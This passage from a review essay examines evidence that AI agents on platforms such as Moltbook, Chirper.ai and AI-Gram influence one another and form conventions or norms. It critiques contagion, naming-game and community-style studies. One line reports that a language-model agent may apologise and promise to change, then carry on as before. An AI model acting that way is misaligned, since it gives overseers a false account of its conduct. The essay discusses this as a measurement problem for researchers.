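The contact test would easily miss a brief effect. Suppose a post p influences only the next thing the agent writes, raising that text's similarity to p by 0.3. Averaged over 20 posts, the increase is 0.015. There are enough comments that the mean of Δ could reveal an increase that small. But the paper's argument relies on the overlap between two broad distributions, and they would overlap with or without this effect.

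It would also miss changes that leave the subject the same. If one agent persuades another to distrust a currency, the second will go on writing about that currency, and its embeddings may hardly change. An agent that copies a better backup procedure into its files may never post about it.

Another problem is that agents presumably comment on posts close to what they are already writing about. If that interest then fades, their writing becomes less similar to the post, which could cancel out the effect of real influence. Comparing with a random post from the same day doesn't correct for this. A better baseline would be a post that was just as similar to the agent's recent writing but that the agent did not comment on.

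The results may also describe only a few accounts. Ten accounts wrote 42% of the comments in this dataset, and the top three wrote a quarter. An account needs 40 posts to fill both windows, while the average author had written 7.5. If the most active commenters also posted that much, and each comment counts as one event, a handful of automated accounts could determine the outcome.

A more mundane explanation for the feedback result is that many agents may not have known their scores. The heartbeat instructions did not yet tell them to check the replies to their own posts. The scores may also contain little information. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a median score of 0 in a 100-day archive of the site. When most of an agent's ten posts have the same score, the choice of the top and bottom three is arbitrary, and Net Progress will be near zero whatever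 the agent does.

The tests make it unlikely that there was a large, sustained shift in subject among busy accounts during Moltbook's first twelve days. The longer archive supports this, since long-standing members of a community did not grow more alike in language, and much of the community's character came from newcomers who already fitted in.

### Influential members

Li and colleagues also looked for agents with lasting influence. They built a reply network for each day and calculated each agent's PageRank, a score that is high for agents that receive comments from other high-scoring agents. The top ten agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days, but much of that fall came from growth in the network. It had only 19 agents on 28 January, so the top ten had to hold at least 53% of the total, and by 4 February it had 23,262.

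They then ranked the agents by score each day and cut the list at the largest gap between neighbouring scores. If the scores began 0.050, 0.048, 0.020, 0.018, the first two agents would be "supernodes". There were fewer than ten on any day, as expected, because the largest gap in a very unequal distribution is nearly always close to the top. The supernodes also kept changing, which is more informative. But a daily ranking depends heavily on whose post happened to do well that day, and an agent can attract comments without changing what the commenters write later.

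Finally, the team published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users, notable posts or anything else worth recommending. Thirty got no comments. Five of the other 15 got comments that named an account or post, but only one got valid references, and those were inconsistent. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents have no shared view of who matters.

The 30 threads with no comments don't support that conclusion. They show only that the questions attracted less interest than usual, since 81% of posts in the dataset had at least one comment. The other 15 threads do suggest that agents could not readily name prominent members. But this measures recall, and an agent, like a person, can pick up an idea without remembering who it came from.

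### Influence without memory

All of this would be unsurprising if Moltbook's agents forgot everything between sessions, but whether they do is disputed. Li, Han and colleagues say the agents appear to have no explicit autobiographical memory.

What an agent posts at time t depends on its model M, its instructions I, any notes N it has kept, and the text F it reads at the time:

P(Yₜ | M, I, Nₜ, Fₜ).

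An agent cannot change after contact if it keeps no notes and its owner leaves the model and instructions alone. What it read last week can then affect today's post only through what it reads today.

An agent's behaviour can still change for a long time, because the site stores text. If the agent sees its own recent posts whenever it wakes, one post written under another agent's influence can shape the next. The agent may also see the same idea again when others repeat it, and votes may keep the original post near the top of the feed. The agents on the wiki that OpenAI's models discovered helped each other through stored text without remembering anything. The effect would end if someone deleted the text.

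This can count as lasting influence if the goal is to predict what a population will do next week, because it makes little difference to that prediction whether a plan survives in the agents' notes or on a page they all keep reading. It isn't socialization in the sense of an agent acquiring a habit.

For an agent with no notes, the contact test, which compares 20 posts before and after a comment, mostly measures whether the feed kept returning to the same subject. Comparing posts from the few minutes after a comment with posts from the next day would separate effects within a session from effects that outlast it. An experiment could give only some agents a memory to show what memory adds, and ideally would keep another group out of contact altogether.

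### Similar neighbours without influence

Other studies start by observing that linked agents resemble each other. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, explain why this is weak evidence of influence. They imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, they may have become friends because they both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may have been collapsing. Holding Joey back would make Ian less likely to jump in the first case, but would make no difference in the other two.

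The same problem arises with posts. Suppose an agent's hidden traits, such as its owner's instructions, affect both what it writes and whom it follows, and agent i follows agent j. What j wrote yesterday is evidence about j's traits and, because i chose to follow j, about i's traits too. It therefore helps predict what i will write today, even if i never reads it.

Adjusting for i's own earlier posts does not solve this, because those posts reveal i's traits only imperfectly. Shalizi and Thomas prove that researchers cannot identify influence from such observations unless they make strong assumptions about the form of the relationships or measure the traits that matter. On Moltbook, researchers can't see the owners' instructions, which are probably the most important of those traits.

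One proposed way around the problem, using links that run in only one direction, can suggest influence where there is none. The reasoning is that if Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, Joey should influence Ian more than the reverse, whereas a shared background should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas simulated a network of 400 people with hidden traits and no influence, and the estimated effect was still larger in the expected direction in about 77% of 5,000 runs, compared with about half if there were no bias. This matters for Moltbook because most links in its reply network are one-way.

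Influence can also be mistaken for the effect of a trait. In another of their simulations, people copy their neighbours' choices, and people with the same trait tend to be neighbours. The trait has no effect on choices, but it comes to predict them. Similarly, agents running on the same model might pick up a phrase from each other, and an observer might wrongly attribute the phrase to the model.

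*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) describes another source of confounding besides homophily: linked people also tend to share surroundings. Linked agents, for example, might be in the same submolt and all see the same popular post.

### How far matching helps

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing agents that were similar to begin with. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, did this for 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger, some of whom adopted a new mobile service in 2007. They estimated how likely each user was to have a friend who had adopted the service, using 46 characteristics, including location, phone use and the kinds of pages the user viewed. They then paired users who had such a friend with users who were equally likely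 to have one but did not.

In the first two-week comparison, users with at least one adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as their matched partners. Across the comparisons, methods without matching overestimated influence by 300–700%. Homophily explained just over half of the adoptions among users with adopter friends. The remaining 49.8% is an upper limit on influence, since friends may also have been alike in ways the 46 characteristics did not capture.

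Further research suggests that the estimate of influence depends heavily on which characteristics are used for matching. In *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) inferred people's preferences from their earlier adoptions. Matching on these preferences reduced the estimate more than matching on the earlier adoptions themselves or on other observable characteristics.

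*Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (Eckles and Bakshy, 2017) compares observational estimates of peer influence with the results of an experiment. Facebook randomly hid some of the links that users' friends had shared, which revealed how much seeing a link made people share it. Without adjustment, observational data overstated the effect by 320%. Adjusting for demographic variables hardly helped. Adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91% of the error, and adjusting for more than 3,700 kinds of past behaviour removed over 97%.

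This is encouraging for research on agents, because their past posts are public. Researchers could match an agent that commented on a post with one that had written similar things but never commented on it. But Eckles and Bakshy warn that adjustment may work less well for rare or new behaviour. In Moltbook's first weeks nearly everything was new, and the typical account was active for only a few minutes, so it had almost no history to match on.

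Tests that compare an agent with its own past, like the contact test, avoid part of the problem. Stable traits affect the posts before and after contact equally, so they drop out of Δ. Only changes around the time of contact can make the result misleading.

### Sentiment on Moltbook

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied whether moods spread among Moltbook's agents. They used a language model to label 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments as negative, neutral or positive. The model's labels matched human labels on 84% of a sample of 300. They then compared each comment with the message it answered.

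| Message answered | Negative reply | Neutral reply | Positive reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.7% | 53.4% | 17.0% |
| Neutral | 17.4% | 55.6% | 27.0% |
| Positive | 11.3% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| All comments | 19.6% | 53.8% | 26.6% |

The table doesn't support their main conclusion that agents neutralise negativity. Most replies to negative messages are neutral, but so are about 54% of all comments, and neutral replies are no more common after a negative message than elsewhere. When the researchers shuffled the replies at random, the share of neutral replies to negative messages was again 54%.

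Some sentiment does carry over from message to reply. Shuffling the replies reduced the share of negative replies to negative messages by ten percentage points, from 29.7% to 19.6%. Positive sentiment seems to carry over more strongly. Of the replies to positive messages, 45.1% were positive, against 26.6% overall. Some of this could come from the subject rather than the mood. A post about stolen passwords and a practical reply to it will both contain words that a classifier labels negative, and shuffling across the whole site breaks up subjects as well as moods. Comparing each reply with others in the same submolt would give a better estimate of how much mood carries over.

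These figures concern single replies. To look for a longer effect, Ben chaabane and colleagues correlated the average sentiment of each day's posts with that of comments on the same day (0.550) and on the next day (0.540). They expected contagion to make the next-day correlation higher. Because it wasn't, they concluded that moods hardly persist. But agents on Moltbook often reply within a minute, so real contagion could show up on the same day. A slow change in who was using the site could also produce both correlations without any contagion. The comparison therefore can't show whether there was lasting influence.

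They also report that negative posts get 3.6 times as many comments as neutral ones (an average of 1.54 against 0.43). Token-minting and other transactional posts may account for most of that gap, since they made up most of the posts in Ayan's data but drew few comments. If Ayan's proportions hold here and the classifier labelled all the transactional posts neutral, the other neutral posts averaged about 1.5 comments, almost the same as the negative ones.

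The comparison with humans in the paper's title relies on earlier research. The team did not analyse human posts in the same way, so these data can't establish that people pass on negative moods more than agents do, though that may well be true.

### Growing alike on Chirper.ai

The agents on Chirper.ai have a record of their past posts and actions, so lasting influence is easier to imagine there. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, by Farnoosh Hashemi and Michael Macy, covers 32,000 of them and seven million posts from April 2023 to May 2024. When an agent followed an account, that account was already, on average, 1.91 times as similar to it as the accounts it didn't follow. The similarity of linked agents then grew about sixfold over a year.

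Hashemi and Macy tried to rule out the agents' backstories, the character descriptions that their owners write, as the cause. They repeated the analysis with 4,805 agents that had no backstory and again found a large rise. The check is useful, and the rise is the most striking sign of lasting influence in any of the field studies, but it is still hard to interpret.

Part of the rise in similarity may come from how similarity is calculated. Each agent's embedding is an average over its posts, which becomes less noisy as the number of posts grows. Suppose two posts by the same agent have a similarity of 0.2, and two posts by different linked agents have a similarity of 0.1. Comparing one post from each agent gives 0.10, while comparing averages of 100 posts from each gives 0.48, even though neither agent has changed. To avoid this, the analysis would need to use the same number of posts at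 every point in time.

The whole platform may also have become more uniform, for instance because Chirper.ai changed the model or the instructions that all its agents share. Agents that never linked would then have grown more alike as well. One would therefore want to calculate

(rise in similarity among linked pairs) − (rise among equally similar pairs that never linked).

The study doesn't include this comparison, and Hashemi and Macy describe their work as descriptive rather than causal.

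Two further results are ambiguous for similar reasons. Agents' posts drifted away from their backstories over time. Other agents could have caused this, but an agent that keeps rereading its own posts might drift without any contact with others. Information about an agent's neighbours also improved predictions of its political leaning, raising the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 100) from 64.2 to 69.2. Homophily would produce the same improvement, since agents that follow liberals are more likely to be liberal to begin with.

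### Images on AI-Gram

*AI-Gram* (Shin, 2026) separates the effect of contact on a reply from its effect on the agent more clearly than the text-based studies do. AI-Gram is a social network of 1,007 agents that post images. Every 10 to 45 minutes, an agent looks at its feed and its own recent posts, and GPT-4o chooses its next action. If the agent answers an image with an image, GPT-4o looks at the original and writes a prompt for a separate image generator.

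These replies formed 498 chains, one of them 60 images deep. Neighbouring images in a chain had an average similarity of 0.702, against 0.626 for random pairs, so the replies depended on the images they answered. The agents mostly took up the subject and kept their own style. In one chain, a lion was drawn in the style of a medieval manuscript, then as a graphic novel, a mandala and in several other styles.

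Shin tested whether contact changed an agent's later images by calculating a "Visual Contagion Index". The index measures how similar an agent's images in one three-day period were to those its contacts had posted in the period before, minus their similarity to images from randomly chosen agents. The average over 457 observations was 0.0011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0028 to 0.0048.

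The interval is narrow, but the result is puzzling because Shin also found that linked agents' images were 1.2 times as similar as those of unlinked agents. That difference alone should make the index clearly positive, even if no agent changes. Shin therefore regards the zero as a cautious estimate. The zero could equally mean that agents became less similar to their contacts, or that the index misses existing similarity.

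Agents that received more criticism changed their style slightly less afterwards, which Shin compares to people becoming more stubborn under pressure. The correlation is only −0.084, and it may be another effect of averaging. Agents that post more probably receive more criticism, and their average style also looks steadier because it is averaged over more images. Shin acknowledges that posting activity could confound the result.

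Shin's evidence for contagious themes is weaker still. The study sorted images into 90 themes and counted how many other agents posted on a theme within 48 hours of its first appearance. It multiplied that number by three to allow for unobserved spread and called a theme "super-critical" if the result was above 1, so a single other agent was enough. The average of 4.13 corresponds to fewer than 1.4 other agents per theme, and with thousands of images in 90 groups, many of these agents could have posted on the same theme by coincidence.

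The agents' styles may be stable because of how AI-Gram works. Everything an agent reads begins with a description of its artistic identity, it has no lasting memory of other agents, and the image generator never sees other agents' pictures. Shin expects that changing any of these would make the agents easier to influence, but has not tested this. The paper proposes a randomised test of criticism, in which three hostile agents would comment on the posts of 20 agents for a week and leave 20 similar agents alone.

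## Norms and shared conventions

A group's behavior can become uniform without any member changing, so evidence about individual agents isn't enough to determine whether a population has norms. Researchers have looked for norms in laboratory games, where groups of agents have to agree on a name, and in Moltbook's communities.

### Habits, conventions and norms

A shared habit is anything that most members of a group do, for whatever reason. For example, copies of one model might all give newcomers the same greeting without ever having interacted with each other.

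Whether a member of a group follows a convention depends on what the other members do. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis analysed regularities such as driving on the left. Either side works equally well if everyone picks the same one. Each driver keeps left because the others do, and would keep right if the others did. Such a rule can last without enforcement because a driver who breaks it is likely to be among the first harmed.

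Norms also cover cases where people are tempted to break the rule, as when someone in a queue would be served sooner by pushing in. In *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues that people follow a norm if they expect most others to follow it and believe that others think they ought to, perhaps with punishment if they don't. Conventions and norms both involve interaction, because members would act differently if the others did, whereas a habit need not involve any.

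Both definitions rely on expectations, which cannot be observed in a log of posts. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) therefore defines a norm by what the group does. A norm is a regularity that members maintain by rewarding or punishing each other, and different groups in similar conditions must be able to settle on different regularities. Animals that all drink at the only water hole in a dry landscape have no norm, because nobody maintains the pattern. Trading firms that race to react to prices milliseconds sooner do penalise each other, by taking the slower firm's profits. But this isn't a norm either, because every such market ends up as fast as technology allows.

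Under this definition, a failure to coordinate can count as a punishment, so conventions like driving on the left qualify as norms. Bicchieri would distinguish conventions from norms. The distinction matters in research on agents because most of the experiments study conventions, while claims about Moltbook tend to concern enforcement.

### What evidence a norm needs

Four kinds of evidence would support the claim that a group of agents has a norm:

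1. Variation between groups. Groups with the same models, instructions and tasks settle on different behaviour. Anagnou and Salge cite a survey of more than 300 Indian villages in which nearly everyone within a village divided harvests on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall.
2. Persistence when members change. The behaviour survives after newcomers replace the original members, and the newcomers did not already behave that way.
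3. Sanctions. Members respond differently to those who conform and those who don't.
4. Response to sanctions. Members who meet with disapproval change what they do, and the regularity weakens if nobody can sanction anyone.

The fourth is the easiest to get wrong with language models. Anagnou and Salge warn that an agent may apologise and promise to change, then carry on as before, so researchers have to measure actions rather than statements about them. They suggest replaying the logs of a deployed system without the channels for reward and punishment, to see whether the regularity persists.

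### The naming game

The best evidence that agents can form conventions comes from the naming game, in which pairs of players try to pick the same name for something. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports a version with 24 agents that all used the same model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw its score and a record of its last five interactions, including what its partners had picked. The instructions did not tell the agents that they were part of a population.

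Matches were rare at first, but every population came to use a single letter. Populations of three of the four models agreed within 15 rounds, while those of Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed, as did agents choosing among 26 letters. Separate runs with the same model settled on different letters, which meets the requirement of variation between groups.

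The agents affected each other. In tests of Llama 3.1 with only two letters, an agent whose first choice matched its partner's repeated it 99.4% of the time. After a mismatch, it switched to the other letter 97.3% of the time. Only the contents of the memory differ between these two cases, as the counterfactual test requires.

A population can agree without interaction, however, if its members already favour the same name. If an isolated agent picks name i with probability pᵢ, two agents that have never had any contact will match with probability

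Σ pᵢ².

Two agents that choose independently from ten names have a 10% chance of picking the same one if all the names are equally likely. If each agent has an 80% probability of picking one particular name and the others share the rest equally, the chance of a match is 64%. Flint Ashery and colleagues found such a preference for one name when they offered the whole alphabet, with both isolated agents and populations overwhelmingly picking A. The ten letters in the main experiment did not include A, and each agent saw them in a new random order every time.

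### How a group gets a preference its members seem to lack

Some letters became the convention more often than others, even when isolated agents showed no detectable preference. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias, and they traced it in Llama 3.1 with the letters Q and M. With an empty memory, the model picked M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, consistent with an even split. By an agent's third interaction, the probability of picking M had risen to 56.3%.

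The rise comes from how the model handles repeated failure. An agent that fails with M and then Q goes back to M 84.8% of the time, while one that fails with Q and then M goes back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Agents therefore choose M more often and match on it more often, and they nearly always repeat a choice that succeeded.

The bias is collective only in a limited sense. It follows from how one copy of the model responds to different histories, although it doesn't appear when isolated agents are tested with empty memories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured those responses in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, a follow-up from the same group. With two words and a memory of five interactions, there are 1,365 possible memories. They recorded a model's choice probabilities for each and used these to simulate populations, which behaved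 much like populations of real agents. Testing a single agent can therefore reveal what a group will do, but only if the test includes the histories that a group would produce.

### Why large groups can all agree

The follow-up also shows a weakness in using variation between groups as evidence of interaction. GPT-4o populations choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 59.9% of runs with three agents, 72.0% with ten, 98.1% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000. Chance early choices can determine the outcome in a small group, but in a large one they average out and the model's bias determines it. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

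Anagnou and Salge conclude that above this size the shared word is no longer a norm, because no other outcome can occur. That is consistent with their definition, but the agents are still interacting, since each one picks its word according to what its partners picked. An observer who saw a hundred large populations all settle on the same word could easily mistake this for a shared habit.

Comparing groups with isolated agents can reveal interaction that comparisons between groups may miss. Isolated Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" preferred "straight", but populations of six or more favoured "gay". A habit that each agent already had could not produce this reversal.

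Conventions can also differ within one population. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the game 432 times with 16 Gemini agents, each of which could meet only the same three partners. Networks made of tight clusters with few links between them tended to keep several competing conventions. A longer memory made these networks settle sooner, but into a stable division rather than agreement. A search for one site-wide convention on a forum with thousands of communities could therefore miss many local ones.

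### Overturning a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues next tested whether a minority could overturn an established convention. They started with populations whose members remembered only successful matches on one of two letters, then added "committed" agents that always used the other letter. When the share of committed agents passed a critical level, everyone else switched.

In comparable experiments with people, the share of committed members needed to overturn a convention was about 25%. For language models, it ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the majority used. The lowest figure comes from populations of 48, where it amounts to a single agent. Overturning the letter favoured by the model's collective bias took more committed agents than overturning the other.

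Results showing that a committed minority can change a population's convention could easily exaggerate the minority's power. Populations of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents. If a population would have switched anyway, the minority's success is weak evidence of its influence. Each run needs a matching run with no committed agents, and the minority's effect is the difference between them. The same applies to a forum, where a few persistent accounts may promote something that most of the agents were about to take up.

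### Whether the agents just know the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models' training data may have included descriptions of such experiments. They showed the instructions to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled anything in social science, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice, but fewer correctly predicted that everyone would converge. They conclude that the agents may be reproducing published findings rather than organising themselves.

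They also point to a rule in the experiment's code that narrows an agent's options to the last matched name, making further matches on that name more likely. Flint Ashery and colleagues respond that this rule is a standard part of the naming game. The follow-up on group size answers the objection better, because its simulated agents could choose either word at every step and populations still nearly always converged.

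In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that every model they queried described the game as having one opponent. Advice for a two-player game would not produce agreement across a population, because if each pair kept its first successful letter, different pairs would keep different letters. They add that agents following a memorised script would have ignored the committed minorities.

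This is a good defence of the claim that the agents interacted. The fact that players usually converge isn't enough to predict which of ten letters the others will use, so an agent still has to respond to its partners. But Barrie and Törnberg's criticism does limit what follows from the experiment. The instructions supplied the goal and the points, and the models could already pursue such a goal, so the experiment doesn't establish that agents would form conventions where nobody rewards them for matching.

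*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reran the game with twelve small open-weight models, and ten formed conventions. A model's ability to name the experiment did not predict its behaviour, which is evidence against Barrie and Törnberg's explanation, at least for small models.

In Bin Tareaf's runs, six models reached agreement after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect it. In the five models with full records, agents matched on the first name in the list in all of the first twenty interactions. Every agent had seen the same list in the same order, so they could agree without learning anything from each other. When each agent got its own random order, the five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree. They still ended up on the same name as before, which suggests that they also shared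 a preference for the name itself. Bin Tareaf's list seems to have included A, the letter that Flint Ashery and colleagues had left out.

Bin Tareaf also changed the rules so that agents earned points for failing to match, and reports that this did not reverse their tendency to form conventions. Bin Tareaf interprets this as a sign of robustness. But in Lewis's sense, people follow a convention because they benefit from matching. Agents that keep matching when it loses them points are either ignoring the rules or following a habit, so part of what looks like a convention among these small models is probably parallel output.

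### Punishment that backfires

A convention like a shared letter needs no enforcement, so experiments on norms in Bicchieri's sense have to use a game that rewards cheating. In one of Bin Tareaf's experiments, four agents receive 20 points each round and decide how much to put into a common pool. The pool grows and is shared equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each agent does best by keeping its points. In one version, agents can also spend points to take points away from others.

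People usually contribute more when others can punish them, but the option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models with enough data. The models that spent the most on punishment had the largest falls in contributions (a correlation of −0.84). In two models, agents never punished anyone, and their contributions did not change. Agents punished each other and seem to have responded to punishment, but not in a way that upheld the rule, so counting punishments would have been a misleading way to judge whether the rule was working.

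Sanctions can support cheating. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Horiguchi and colleagues in which the instructions made agents highly bold and vengeful. In two of ten runs, almost every agent cheated, and agents that punished cheaters were punished themselves.

### Templates on Moltbook

Agents on Moltbook get no points for matching each other, so norms there would be better evidence that agents form them unprompted than norms in settings that reward matching. *MoltNet*, which covers 148,000 agents and about a million posts up to 28 February 2026, reports that communities converge on their own templates and that agents enforce them.

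The analysis of templates covers 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. The researchers grouped each community's posts into clusters by similarity, then used a language model to judge whether the ten posts closest to the centre of each cluster followed a writing format specific to the community. The model classified 406 of 861 clusters as following such a format, and 130 communities (69%) had at least one of these clusters.

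This is weak evidence of norms. The ten posts nearest the centre are the ones most alike, and they could all come from the same account. The judge also received only one community's posts at a time, so it couldn't check whether other communities used the same format. The "at least one" criterion is also lenient, because communities had 4.6 clusters on average. A judge that wrongly found a norm in one cluster in five would find at least one in up to 64% of communities.

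To check the judge, the researchers used token-minting posts, which follow a protocol called mbc-20 and are easy to find by searching for its code. The judge's descriptions of clusters agreed almost perfectly with the search results. This shows that the judge can recognise a fixed format, but not that it can recognise a norm. Agents that mint tokens presumably use the exact string because the protocol requires it, not because other agents expect it of them.

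The analysis lacks the evidence needed to distinguish a norm from a repeated format. Researchers could count how many accounts use each template and check whether new accounts adopt it after posting differently elsewhere. They could also compare the votes and replies for posts that use the template with those for posts that don't.

### Complaints and warnings

*MoltNet*'s evidence of enforcement also comes from token posts. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. In communities unrelated to cryptocurrency, the researchers found 886 different posts discussing the protocol. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as one that called "every other post" minting spam. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that had both token posts and discussion of them, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed the protocol but had received no token posts. *MoltNet* describes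 the complaints in the second group as enforcement across community boundaries.

Unlike a template, a complaint expresses disapproval. But agents in different communities could all have seen the same flood of token posts in the site's main feed. If each complained separately, they were reacting to the same thing and not to each other, like Weber's pedestrians opening their umbrellas in the rain. There were nearly 2,000 token posts for every complaint, and *MoltNet* doesn't report whether any account stopped minting after someone objected. The complaints are at best evidence of sanctions, not of a response to them.

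Md Motaleb Hossen Manik and Ge Wang studied a more direct form of disapproval in *OpenClaw agents on Moltbook* (2026). According to *MoltNet*, they found that posts containing instructions other agents could carry out were significantly more likely than other posts to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. These warnings address a particular author and depend on what the author wrote, so they are better evidence of uptake than complaints about the feed.

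Agents that warn each other about risky instructions on a forum may not be enforcing a norm of the group. Developers train chatbots to warn people about risky commands, and an agent would probably give the same warning in a private conversation. Anagnou and Salge call this kind of behaviour an emulated regularity, meaning that people maintained it in the communities whose writing the model learned from, but the agents have never maintained it among themselves. Showing the same posts to the same models outside the forum would show how many of the warnings do not depend on the community. Tracking the agents that posted risky instructions would show whether those that received warnings went on to post fewer than similar agents that did not.

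### Why two studies disagree about rewards

Votes could enforce norms without complaints if agents wrote more of what earned them votes. *MoltNet* reports that agents respond strongly to such rewards. Li, Li and Zhou found no response to feedback, though they measured something different.

| | Li, Li and Zhou | *MoltNet* |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Scores of ten consecutive posts | The agent's single highest-voted post |
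| Outcome | Whether later posts resemble the high-scoring ones more than the low-scoring ones | Share of posts that come after the top post; similarity of posts to the agent's profile |
| Control | Scores shuffled among the posts | None reported |
| End of data | 8 February | 28 February |
| Result | Same as with shuffled scores | Up to about 60% of posts come after the top post; similarity to the profile falls from 0.345 to 0.256 |

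Both results could be correct, because an agent can post more often without changing what it writes about, and can move away from its profile without moving toward what others upvoted. But the changes *MoltNet* reports may not be responses to votes.

*MoltNet* takes a share above 50% as a sign that votes encouraged an agent to post. If votes had no effect and the top post could equally well be any of an agent's n posts, the expected share after it would be

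(n − 1) / 2n.

The share expected by chance is 25% for an agent with two posts, 40% with five and just under 50% with a hundred. *MoltNet* reports that the observed share falls from about 60% among the agents with the most karma to about 35% among those with little. Agents with three or four posts would be expected to reach the lower figure by chance, so the decline may only mean that agents with less karma post less.

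The 60% is above chance, but anything that makes agents post more over time would have this effect. Token minting is an obvious candidate. The largest wave came on 9 February, one day after Li, Li and Zhou's data end. If an agent's most popular post dates from early February and its owner then has it mint hundreds of tokens, the agent will seem to have responded to its success by posting more. It will also seem to have abandoned its persona, because strings of code don't resemble its profile. *MoltNet* doesn't mention excluding token posts from either calculation.

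Similarity to profiles was falling regardless of votes. Among agents active for at least a week, it averaged 0.509 over their first day and 0.476 over their first seven days. A fair test would pick a random post from each agent, treat it as the top one and repeat both calculations without token posts. Until someone runs that test, Li, Li and Zhou's null result has the better control, although their test also had weaknesses.

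### Communities that grow apart

*Attraction, Not Adaptation* follows Moltbook's communities for longer and examines their membership more closely. Li, Han and colleagues selected 42 communities with at least 50 agents and 500 posts each, excluding the huge default one, for a total of 377,018 posts by 46,258 agents. The analysis covers 18 weeks from late January, which would run to the end of May, but the paper gives 6 May as the end of its data.

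To measure how far two communities' vocabularies differ, the researchers calculated how often each community used each of 10,000 common words in a given week. If P and Q are the two sets of frequencies and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly a community spreads its use of words, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2.

The measure is zero if both communities use every word equally often. Its average over all 861 pairs of communities rose from 0.39 in the first week to 0.52 in the last. The measure rose in 816 pairs, and the trend was statistically significant in 443 of these.

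Some of the rise in divergence could come from a fall in activity. When two communities post little in a week, each uses only a small part of its vocabulary, so they look more different than they are. The smallest communities averaged about 40 posts a week. The paper's robustness tests don't address this, but calculating the divergence from equal numbers of words each week would. The growing differences may also be more about subject than style. For example, the community for agent infrastructure moved from general technical terms to the language of regulation.

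Posts grew significantly more alike within 12 of the 42 communities and significantly less alike within eight, including those for introductions and memory. Smaller, specialised communities were more likely to converge.

Li, Han and colleagues then asked whether the convergence came from members adapting to each other. They repeated the analysis with only the agents active in at least 10 of the 18 weeks, which was possible in 31 communities. In most of these, the long-standing members either grew no more alike or became less alike. None of the communities that had converged as a whole showed significant convergence among these members.

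Newcomers' first posts already resembled the community they joined. Across 21,849 arrivals, these posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to that community and 0.34 to a randomly chosen other community. Agents that conformed more than the median stayed longer (3.69 weeks against 3.40) and posted more often (8.1 times a week against 6.8).

### How a style can emerge without anyone changing

Suppose a community has 100 agents, half of which write tersely and half chattily, and no agent ever changes its style. Each week, 10% of the terse agents and 30% of the chatty ones leave. Twenty newcomers arrive, 16 of them terse, because the community appeals more to terse agents. After one week, 61 of the 100 agents are terse. After two weeks, the share is 69%, and it levels off at 92%. An observer comparing posts from the beginning and the end would see a house style emerge.

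The change in a community's average style from one week to the next splits into three parts:

m₂ − m₁ = (S₂ − S₁) + a(N − S₂) + b(S₁ − L).

Here m₁ and m₂ are the averages in the two weeks, and S₁ and S₂ are the corresponding averages for agents present in both weeks. N is the average for newcomers, who make up a share a of the second week's agents, and L is the average for leavers, who make up a share b of the first week's. The first term is adaptation, the second attraction and the third retention. If terse agents count as 1 and chatty ones as 0, the first week's rise of 11 percentage points consists of 0 from adaptation, 4.75 from attraction and 6.25 from retention.

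Li, Han and colleagues don't calculate these shares, but their figures suggest that retention matters less on Moltbook than in this example. The difference in how long agents stay is only about two days, and part of it may come from how the study measures conformity. The study compares each post with the average of all the other posts in the community that week, including the same agent's, so a busy agent will look conforming partly because its own posts resemble each other. Leaving out all of an agent's posts when calculating the average would remove this effect.

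Attraction has better support, but some of what looks like attraction may be adaptation. A person who joins a forum typically takes weeks or months to pick up its style, so a human newcomer who fits in at once probably wrote that way already. But a language model can read ten posts and imitate them immediately, so its first post in a community may already be adapted to what it has just read.

The researchers checked whether newcomers' profiles explained the match. Similarity between profile and community accounted for only 5.6% of the variation in how well first posts fitted, and agents with uninformative profiles also fitted in. This suggests that stated interests do not fully explain the match, but owners' private instructions or imitation could. Comparing each newcomer's first post with its earlier writing elsewhere would help to separate these two explanations, but this is possible only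 for a minority, because *MoltNet* found that 85.6% of agents took part in just one community. Otherwise, separating them would require an experiment in which identical new agents read different communities before their first post.

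## Human operators, platform instructions and shared models as common causes

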